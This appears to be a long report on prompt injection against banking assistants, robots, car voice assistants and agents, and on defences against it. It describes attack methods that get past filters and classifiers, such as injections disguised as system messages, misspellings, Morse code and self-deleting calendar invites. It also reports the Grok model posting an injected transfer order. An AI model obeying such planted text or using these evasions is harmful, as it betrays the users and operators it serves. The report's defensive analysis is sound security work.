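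Dorzhiev ran three written injections 100 times each on five models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, went to the wrong zone every time, as did the much smaller Gemma 3n. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always resisted an open request to ignore earlier instructions, but always followed injections formatted to look like system messages or parts of a prompt template. Size did not predict resistance in these tests, but with only five models, the differences may come from how each developer trained them.

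The robot's design made these attacks easier. It took its normal instruction from the same label, so an attacker who could replace the label could have written the other destination on it. The results show how models handle two conflicting orders in one text, but not that a sign can override an order the operator gave the robot separately.

Dorzhiev tested spoken attacks by converting the three injections into synthetic speech, transcribing each once and running each transcript 30 times on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two injections worked every time, and the third worked in 29 runs. Transcription had destroyed the third injection's special formatting, but the model still identified the intended destination. The recordings were clean and were not played aloud in a real room, so the test did not measure whether background noise or distance would protect a robot.

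The sensor attack used false readings from a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Software turned the readings into a short description of which directions were clear and added it to the model's prompt. In all 90 runs with false readings, the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended. But stopping is sensible when obstacles are reported on nearly every side, and the attacker already had access to the robot's internal messages. Dorzhiev acknowledges that anyone with this access could send commands straight to the motors. False readings would be harder to investigate than direct commands, because the robot's movements would look reasonable given its log.

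Dorzhiev also built a filter that blocked all the known injections. Against 19 reworded or disguised versions, it let a successful attack through in 58 of 570 trials. All 58 came from two of the versions, one of which used a synonym missing from the filter's word list.

### Changing a few letters in a robot's instruction

Attacks on a VLA have to work over a whole sequence of movements. If a changed instruction makes an arm reach slightly to the left, the next camera picture looks different, and the model chooses its next movement from that picture. An attack that works on the first picture may therefore fail a few seconds later.

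In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to an instruction that would redirect a robot's whole sequence of actions. In their main example, the instruction is to put a bowl on the stove. The attacker slightly misspells the instruction, without mentioning any other destination, and the robot puts the bowl on a plate.

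To find such a misspelling, the attacker runs the robot once with the original instruction and once with an explicit instruction to use the plate. Software generates altered versions of the original and discards any that mention the plate or no longer read like the original command. It compares the movements each version produces with those from the two runs, then tries out the versions whose movements are most like those from the plate instruction. The pictures from these trials go into the next round of comparisons, so the search also accounts for what happens after the robot has started to go wrong.

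The paper also gives an upper limit on how far the robot can end up from the attacker's goal. Suppose that at step k the robot's action differs by εₖ from the one that would lead to the plate. After K steps, the difference between the actual outcome and the attacker's intended one is at most

L × Σ α^(K−1−k) εₖ, for k from 0 to K − 1

L measures how strongly a change in the robot's action can affect its next position and surroundings, and α measures how much an existing difference can grow in one step. If α is greater than 1, early differences matter most because they have more steps in which to grow. A misspelling that keeps all the differences small enough is therefore certain to achieve the attacker's goal.

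The attack succeeded in over 90 per cent of simulated cases on seven of nine VLAs, and in 82.8 and 88.6 per cent on the other two. It changed an average of 3.4 characters. These rates cover only scenes in which the robot could complete both the original task and the attacker's task when directly asked to. Similar changes also worked on a real robot arm with six joints.

Correcting the spelling reduced the attack's success rate on one model from 95.1 to 31.8 per cent. Replacing each instruction with the closest one on an approved list reduced it to 7.4 per cent and preserved 94.2 per cent of the robot's normal performance. However, a robot with this second defence can do only the tasks on the list.

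An attacker who can edit the instruction could name the other destination directly, so the misspelling is useful only if a person or program checks the text first. The attacker also needs the same model and a copy of the task for many practice runs. Puthumanaillam and colleagues changed only the instruction, so their results do not show whether a vision-language-action model would follow a written note in front of its camera.

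### Voice assistants in cars

A car's voice assistant is usually separate from the system that steers. Stappen, Turan and colleagues (2026) name three voice assistants in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants*: BMW's, which uses Amazon's Alexa technology; Volkswagen's, which uses ChatGPT; and Mercedes-Benz's, which uses Google's Gemini. Such assistants can already control the climate, windows and lighting, use services such as navigation and reservations, and remember the driver's preferences.

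An in-car assistant listens to the driver, but it may also read messages, contacts, calendar entries and its own saved memories. It may exchange text with other companies' agents too, for example to book a table. Stappen and colleagues, who work at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, examine a protocol that Google developed for these exchanges. The protocol can confirm which agent sent a message, but it does not check whether the message contains an injection. If an attacker has taken over a restaurant's booking agent, the car can correctly identify that agent and still receive hostile text from it.

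Their taxonomy starts from the people an attack could harm. For the driver and passengers it lists seven things to protect:

| What an attack could harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Life and health | The assistant keeps asking the driver questions on a motorway |
| Mental wellbeing | A false warning says the engine is about to fail |
| Privacy | A saved rule sends the car's location to the attacker |
| Knowledge and beliefs | The assistant recommends an unsafe route |
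| Money and property | Full heating or cooling drains an electric car's battery |
| Reputation | The assistant announces a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues |
| Relationships | The assistant asks relatives for money in the driver's name |

The taxonomy also covers the driver's contacts, other road users and the companies that supply the car and its services. Harm can spread between these groups, for example if a distracted driver hits a pedestrian.

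The second part of the method describes how the attack gets there. A "poison path" carries the hostile text to the assistant, and a "trigger path" gets the assistant to use it. In the Gemini smart-home attack, the calendar invitation was the poison, and the victim triggered it by asking about the week's events. The team's software draws a car's assistant, data stores and outside agents as a network and searches it for such paths. It adds up a cost for each step:

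cost of a step = cost of passing on the text + cost of opening a channel + cost of getting the text read

If the assistant checks new messages automatically, the last step takes little effort. If the text sits in a memory that the assistant rarely opens, the attacker needs another trick to make the assistant open it. The software shows which paths exist and which take the fewest steps. It treats every link as equally easy to exploit, so the shortest path is not necessarily the most likely attack.

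Neither Stappen and colleagues nor Burbano and colleagues showed a way for an injected message to reach the driving controls of a production car. Stappen and colleagues did not attack any car, and they leave tests on production systems to future work. The functions they list as already available to assistants do not include steering, braking or acceleration. The closest result comes from the small robot car in the corridor, whose developer had let a VLM choose between stopping and driving on.

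An assistant can still make a journey dangerous without controlling the car. Research cited in the taxonomy found that a driver's attention can take up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction. A false engine warning in fast traffic might make the driver brake suddenly. A busy driver may also approve a request they would question at home, which makes confirmation a weaker safeguard.

### Attacks that only stop the machine

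Some attackers may be satisfied if a robot does nothing. In the simulated kitchen, Nagaraja and colleagues told a robot that the fridge it was supposed to fill was leaking and the food should go somewhere else. In nine of ten runs, the robot completed neither its original task nor the attacker's. It apparently treated the fridge as unusable but could not carry out the alternative. Of their five kinds of injection, this was the least effective at making the robot do what the attacker asked, but it kept any food from reaching the fridge in all ten runs.

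In Dorzhiev's simulation, two of the three sets of false LiDAR readings made the robot stop, in one case even though the way ahead was clear. It stopped in all 60 of these runs. This kind of attack doesn't need a complicated plan, and the model is unlikely to refuse because stopping seems cautious.

The consequences of stopping depend on the machine and where it is. A sorting arm that stops may only delay production, although it may hold up a whole line. A car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash, and a drone has to land somewhere before its battery runs out. A developer also cannot simply tell a robot to ignore written warnings, because a robot that carries on past a genuine notice about a leak or a blocked exit could hurt someone.

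## Have criminals used such attacks?

Researchers carried out the attacks on banking assistants, medical AI and robots described so far, without stealing anything or hurting anyone. Criminals have also begun to try prompt injection. In May 2026, one attacker used it to take tokens worth at least $150,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Most other evidence of criminal use shows attempts with no confirmed victims.

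### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about these attacks comes in four kinds. In a laboratory test, researchers control both the attack and the system. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed a user's own policies to lift a spending cap. Signs also misdirected a small robot car in a laboratory test. In a demonstration, researchers attack a product that real customers use, as Vissers and Van hamme did with bunq's assistant. Other researchers search for hostile text already planted in real web pages or messages. Finally, there are confirmed cases of loss or injury.

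A rough formula connects them:

recorded cases = injections that reach a system × share that succeed × share that somebody notices and reports

A laboratory test estimates the share of prompt injection attacks that succeed under conditions the researchers chose. A demonstration proves that an attack can succeed against one real product, but it is little evidence of how often criminals attack that product, because the testers pick the product, revise the text until it works and often play the victim themselves. Counting hostile text on the web gives some idea of how many people are trying, but doesn't show whether any system followed the instructions.

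### Hidden instructions on the open web

In April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang released one of the first large counts of prompt injections on the web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers also included pages from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found 31,206 matches, but many were in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches and kept 15,387 that were genuine instructions to AI systems.

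The search found the injections on 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl sample, or about eight in every million. The true number is higher, because the search could miss unfamiliar wordings, other languages, text in images, pages behind a login and pages that show an injection only to AI agents.

In that sample, the website's own operator had written 81 per cent of the injections, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2 per cent. Many operators seem to have been defending their pages against software that collects text for AI companies. Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 by apparent aim, sometimes giving one injection several:

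| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
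| Steal data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions |

None of these categories covers stealing money, and banking websites had comparatively few injections. That is only mildly reassuring for a bank, because its assistant would encounter hostile text in payment references and uploaded invoices, which a web archive does not contain.

To test whether the injections worked, the team chose 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, making 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent, including six in which the model identified the injection. The rate was 3.9 per cent for plain text, and 8 per cent for small models given plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows a passage was hidden, so the injection looks like part of the article. For the server's complete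 response the rate was 0.2 per cent, but about a quarter of those runs failed with an error, mostly because the input was too long for the model.

These models could only write summaries, so the test does not show how often an agent with tools would have acted on the injected instructions. Most of the injections were also crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of them. A thief could instead tailor the text to one company's agent.

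Google searched the same archive and reported in April 2026 that most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to influence search results or efforts to keep AI away. The few aimed at stealing data looked like experiments. Google found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no totals, so the increase might amount to very few pages.

Some pages containing injections clearly belong to criminals. In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in use.

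*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page designed to take money directly. The page imitated software documentation and told AI coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The security company Zscaler, which found the page, tested its own agent on it with 26 different models, and four made the payment. Mascellino mentions no victims outside this test.

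### Injection tools for sale

Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents. The email security company Proofpoint had published the original research in July as *Notes from Underground*. Its researchers found advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

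The calendar tool sends its injection in a calendar invitation, as in the attack that opened the windows in Tel Aviv, and hides it in what looks like a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar without being accepted. It contained an instruction for the victim's assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instruction. The PDF tool produced an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement. None of the antivirus programs that checked the file flagged it, because it contained a hostile sentence but no malicious code.

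Proofpoint calls these methods experimental, and doubts that an agent would read the text in the place where one version of the PDF puts it. The advertisements show that the sellers expect to find buyers, but not that any buyer has stolen anything. Proofpoint sells protection against email attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it says that criminals have shifted towards attacking AI systems less than many security managers expected.

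### The stolen Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, criminals abused Meta's AI support assistant on a large scale to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset, then opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code that let the attacker choose a new password.

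Hackers put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's account and claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than $500,000. They said the method failed on any account with multi-factor authentication. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. SecurityWeek notes that the true number may be smaller, because some of those counted may have been real owners resetting their own passwords.

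Sources disagree about the cause. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from the newsletter this week in security, says that hackers tricked the chatbot. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the assistant worked as intended, but a bug in separate code kept the system from properly checking whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta may prefer to blame a bug rather than its AI, but the video fits Meta's explanation. The attacker made a plain request, without hiding an instruction or telling the assistant to ignore its rules. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection.

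The Instagram attacker used a chatbot to exploit a missing authorisation check. Even a model immune to prompt injection could not have identified the impostor from the request alone, because it appeared to come from a locked-out customer, and helping such customers was the chatbot's job. Ordinary code could have exposed the impostor by comparing the new address with the one on file.

A bank that mistook this for prompt injection might buy a filter for hostile text, which would not flag a customer's request to change an email address. The bank needs a server that sends security codes only to contact details already on file, whatever the assistant requests. But this check alone would not have stopped the attack on bunq, which used the real customer's session.

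### Morse code and a cryptocurrency wallet

The theft in May 2026 did depend on what an attacker could get a model to write. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, takes instructions through posts on X and automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it. Bankr had created one for Grok's account and treated Grok's posts as orders from the wallet's owner.

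According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), an attacker sent a Grok-linked crypto wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked the wallet's transfer functions. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it to Bankr's bot. The decoded message was an order to send three billion DRB tokens to the attacker. Grok posted the order and Bankr's bot carried it out. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

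BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that an earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but that the developers lost this safeguard when they rewrote the software. Bankr says about 80 per cent of the money has been returned. A group called the DRB Task Force says the attacker did not offer to return the money until the community had obtained his personal details.

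Bankr calls the attack prompt injection, and the label fits better than in the Instagram case, because Grok could have prevented the theft by not addressing a payment order to another bot. Authorisation was weak here as well. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* suggests restricting transfers to approved recipients, limiting spending and requiring human confirmation. Any of these could have stopped the transfer or reduced the loss, even after Grok had posted the order.

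### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

The Grok theft was unusually easy to see because the exchange took place on a public social network and anyone could follow the tokens on a public ledger. A theft through a banking assistant would leave traces in private chats and bank records. Harm to a patient might leave even less evidence. The attacks on medical AI, cars and robots in the previous sections were tests, so they don't show whether real attacks have injured anyone.

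The record is probably short partly because criminals have had few suitable targets. Google says that even a compromised AI system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably in the past. Few vehicles let a language model choose when to brake, and many bank assistants are new. This explanation is getting weaker, at least in banking. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) describes agents that customers have brought in without the banks' approval. The Instagram thefts also suggest that criminals will quickly learn to use an AI system once it offers something they can sell.

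Criminals also have easier ways to steal. Proofpoint suspects that they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. They can send a fake text message to any bank's customers, but an injection has to suit a particular assistant and often works only when the customer asks the right question. The page with the $3 licence key also tried to cheat human programmers, so its owner did not have to rely on AI agents for income.

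Some cases may have gone undetected. Meta took more than six weeks to discover the Instagram thefts, even though they could lock owners out of their accounts. A payment triggered by prompt injection is harder to recognise because it can look like the customer's own mistake. If the injection deletes itself, as the one in Proofpoint's calendar example was meant to, an investigator may never find the cause.

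Even when a company finds the cause, it may not have to publish it. The Instagram figures are public because Meta filed a data breach notice. A bank that refunds a payment caused by prompt injection might record it only as fraud. Public databases do not solve this problem because they depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database's entry on Grok is based on two published articles, and the OECD's monitor collects its cases from news reports.

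There is no sign that criminals have used prompt injection for mass theft from bank customers, probably because they lack targets and have easier crimes available. Thousands of customers would complain about missing money, even if none of them knew why it had gone. Poor detection and reporting could still hide a few injected payments and many more cases of bad medical advice.

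## Can a model be trained or filtered to resist?

The simplest protection for a bank or hospital would be a model that ignored every instruction a stranger had planted. Developers work towards this in three ways. They train the model to rank the developer's and user's instructions above retrieved text, mark retrieved text as data before the model reads it, and run a classifier to detect injections. Each method stops many attacks, but researchers have broken published versions of all three.

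### Training a model to rank its instructions

Suppose a customer asks what a plumber charged, and the plumber's invoice contains a hidden order to email the customer's balance to a stranger. The right answer is the price. Developers collect many examples like this, each with a developer's rule, a user's request, a document containing an injection and the answer the model should give. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more probable. It does this by lowering a quantity called the loss:

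L(θ, a) = −log P(y | s, q, d + a)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is the developer's instructions, q is the user's request, d + a is the document d with the injection a added, and P is the probability the model gives to the right answer, y. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

If the developer trains on a fixed collection of injections, the loss becomes small for those injections and others like them. An attacker looks for a text outside the collection for which the loss is still large. The developer would therefore prefer to find parameters that do well against the worst possible injection:

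min over θ of max over a of L(θ, a)

Nobody can test every possible text, so developers use another model as an automated attacker to write new injections. Google DeepMind (2025) used one to generate injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's request. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

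The same model failed on 3.77 per cent of attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests. Part of the difference probably comes from what the attacker wants the model to do. In a direct injection, the attacker usually wants it to break one of the developer's written rules, which take priority under the ranking. In an indirect injection, the attacker may want something nobody has forbidden, such as forwarding an email.

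Ranking instructions cannot help when the user wants the model to follow those in a document. For example, a customer may tell an agent to make every payment requested in the accountant's latest email. If an attacker has added a request to that email, it has the same rank as the genuine ones.

### Marking retrieved text as data

A developer can mark untrusted text without retraining the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to do this, including delimiting and datamarking. In delimiting, software puts a special symbol before and after the document, and the developer instructs the model in the prompt not to obey anything between the symbols. An attacker who guesses the closing symbol can include it in the document, so that the text after it seems to come from outside the document. Datamarking makes this harder by putting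 a special character between all the words of the document, so that the attacker's sentence looks different from the developer's wherever it appears.

Marking takes few resources and works well against familiar attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried it in AgentDojo, the test environment that includes a simulated bank. They measured success rates as low as 1 per cent for AgentDojo's own injections.

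But a mark only indicates where text came from, and the model still has to learn how to respond to it. Ye and colleagues' experiment with relabelled messages showed that a label can have only a weak effect on a model's internal state. Even a model that responded perfectly to the mark would have to let a retrieved document affect its answer, since that is why the document was retrieved. The false guidelines in the medical tests contained no instructions, so a model could treat them strictly as data and still recommend the wrong treatment.

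### Classifiers that look for injections

A classifier scores each piece of text for how closely it resembles known injections, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold. Developers usually train a small language model for this on a mix of harmless text and past attacks. Anthropic includes classifiers among the safeguards for its browser agent. When an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per test environment, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 per cent against the model with the older safeguards, and 1.4 per cent against the model with improved ones.

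A classifier's threshold is hard to set because injections are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank's assistant reads a million payment references a day, ten of which contain an injection. A classifier that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

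An attacker can also disguise an injection so that the main model can decode it but the classifier can't. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that this is likely when the classifier is the weaker model, but that a classifier as powerful as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. The Morse code in the Grok theft was such a disguise. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly.

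Some text is harmless until the system combines it with something else. Positive Security split its injection across two payment references, so a classifier that checked each reference separately would never have received the whole injection. Checking them together would fix that case, but other cases are harder. Suppose an email says that the plumber has a new bank account and gives the number. The email becomes an attack only if the account belongs to a thief and the customer later asks an agent to pay the bill. An honest plumber might send an email with identical wording, so no classifier could tell the two apart by wording alone, and the bank would have to check who owns the account.

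### What happened when attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and revised until it works. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their published evaluations. None of the 12 withstood the adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

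Ten of the defences deal with prompt injection:

| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attacks that succeeded (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is data | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Over 95 |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text | Over 90 for each |
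| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | 100 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76, or 95 if the attacker knew the defence |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. A defence of the same kind as Prompt Sandwiching had cut successful attacks on the simulated bank to zero in Alizadeh and colleagues' original tests. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them at least 96 per cent of the time.

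The classifiers missed many injections because the text was not obviously harmful or openly meant to replace the user's request. Catching these injections would have meant blocking harmless text much more often. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of protection because they are easy to install and stop simple attacks.

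A fixed test set misleads because it measures the average result over texts chosen earlier, often to attack an older model, while an attacker needs only the one text that works best against this defence. The developer may also have trained the defence on similar examples, in which case a low attack success rate partly reflects that training rather than resistance to new attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* likewise says that testing with weak attacks reveals little about how susceptible a system is.

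The tests gave attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the classifiers received their scores, which a bank would not reveal. Most criminals would have less to work with, though anyone can open an account at a bank and practise on its assistant. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The contestants, who had only limited feedback, together broke every case in a selected set, while the automated attack broke 69 per cent.

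The same pattern appeared in August 2026 with a much stronger model. Willison had been encouraged by 720 failed attempts to attack Anthropic's coding agent. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes what seems to be the same test, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for the agent, which was running on Claude Opus 5, and succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. The attack never told the model to do anything harmful, so ranking instructions or searching for hostile ones could do little to stop it.

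### How well do the models of late 2026 resist?

Most published rates come from the developers' own tests. The table's rates for indirect injection are from The Decoder's 2025 report on Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Digital Applied (2026), TechRepublic, ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

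| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate (per cent) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Gray Swan, older test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7 / 33.6 / 63 | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41 | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Unclear | 0 | The Decoder |
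| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attempt | 3.77 | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Injections in documents and other content | Unclear | 8.5 | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Indirect injection | Unclear | 2.87 | Cross |

None of these figures is for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no rate for Gemini 4 either, but PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims that its benchmark of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known one on which any attack has worked against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss.

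Most of the rates in the table can't be compared with each other. The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 allows 15 attempts, while the 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average for single attempts. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.9623^15, or about 44 per cent, of the time. If attacks always succeeded on the same few test cases and never on the rest, the rate would stay at 3.77 per cent. The true figure lies somewhere between, and the average alone is not enough to narrow it down. The companies also used different attackers and tasks.

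The fairest comparison between companies is probably ctsd's, in which indirect attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 4.8 per cent on Claude Opus 5. But attacks on Opus 5 have succeeded 0, 2.0, 4.8 and roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on who attacked it and how. A bank choosing a model would learn little from any one of these numbers unless the test setup resembled its own assistant.

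Comparisons within a single test are more informative, and they mostly show large improvements:

- In an email test, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5, SecurityWeek reported in 2025.
- In Anthropic's coding test, with 200 attempts per scenario, the rate fell from 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 0.41 per cent for Fable 5.
- In Gray Swan's test, with 15 attempts, it fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5.

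In late 2025, attacks on rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time in Gray Swan's older test. The 2026 test is different, so the fall since then is certainly large but can't be measured exactly.

Progress has been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had put this under a reassuring headline. Both claims can be true, because a model may improve on one test and get worse on another.

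A model can become more resistant to injection without becoming safer in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A customer's assistant needs to resist injection, while refusing malicious requests matters more when the user is the attacker.

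### Is the weakness permanent?

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed, because an LLM lacks the built-in division between instructions and data that made SQL injection fixable. Training, marking and classifiers are all attempts to add that division afterwards, so they make mistakes less likely but not impossible. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

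The optimists mostly aim for less than complete removal. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that with several layers of defence, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 "drops to ~0". One of these layers is a set of probes, which are classifiers that read the main model's internal activations instead of the text. Probes address two of the objections to ordinary classifiers, because they can use whatever the main model has decoded and they work on the injection and the user's request together.

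Their best argument is that banks already tolerate some fraud, and a thief will choose another crime if finding a working injection costs more than it earns. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were also added to models that were much easier to attack than those of late 2026. Developers now train against attackers that keep inventing new injections, which is closer to the min–max problem than training on a fixed list. Models can also often recognise false text when made to check it, as Sakib and colleagues found with patient records.

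A new architecture might go further than training. It could label every token with its source, in a form that no text could imitate, which would give the model something like the two separate inputs that Willison hoped for in 2022. An attacker could not then pass off a document as the user's message. But the model would still have to learn from examples how to use the labels, and documents would still have to influence its answers, so a false guideline could mislead it even if its source were labelled correctly.

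The economic argument also depends on attacks staying expensive, but an attacker can spread the cost of one injection over all of a bank's customers. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red help developers, but criminals may build their own as models improve. The advantage that human contestants had over software in 2025 may not last either.

A useful test would give skilled outsiders full details of the defence and a budget proportional to what a thief could steal, then record how much work their first successful attack took. Testers would repeat it on each new model. If the amount of work kept rising, and an injection that worked on one customer seldom worked on the next, the optimists would be right for most practical purposes. If a few days' work were still enough after several generations of models, better scores on fixed tests would mean little. Rehberger's result is slight evidence for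 the second outcome.

Such a test could prove the optimists wrong, but passing it would not show that a defense will stop every future attack. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A guarantee would have to come from how the model is built, and nobody has yet offered one for a model that reads ordinary language. For now, David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

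## Can a system be built so that a deceived model does little harm?

A designer can assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and build the rest of the system to limit the harm. In such a system, the model only proposes actions, and ordinary code allows or blocks them. This works well for actions that software can check against a rule, such as payments, but less well when the harm comes from false information, such as a wrong account number or dose.

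### Limiting what the model can reach

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about spending has to read transactions, but it doesn't need a payment tool. If it has none, no injection can make it send money.

If an assistant needs to make payments, the bank can add a deterministic safeguard, a check in ordinary code outside the model that always applies the same rule. For example, the code might allow a payment only if the payee is already on the customer's list and the amount is below 200 euros. Rewording the injection doesn't get around this rule, because the code checks only the payee and the amount.

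The check has to cover the details of a tool call as well as the choice of tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to change the account that receives payouts. An agent that manages payouts may have good reason to use the tool that changes this account, so a list of permitted tools would let the call through.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested checks of different strictness against 33 variants of harmful tool calls. They wrote the variants using tricks such as slipping a second address into a list of recipients or writing a number as text. A list of permitted tools let 27 through. Simple checks on the details of each call let 18 through, and more careful ones let through six. The strictest version, which tied every permission to the user's current task, let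 through one.

They then ran the strictest version with two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 per cent of attacks, and the code let it through in 1.3 and 7.7 per cent. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Taking tools away after the model reads a stranger's text

David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant may do only what the stranger could do, which at a bank is almost nothing.

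To apply the rule, software has to record who wrote each piece of text and remove tools when that text enters the prompt. Several people may have written parts of the prompt, so *Conflux* (2026) counts everyone whose input influenced a proposed action, including anyone who controlled which messages reached the model.

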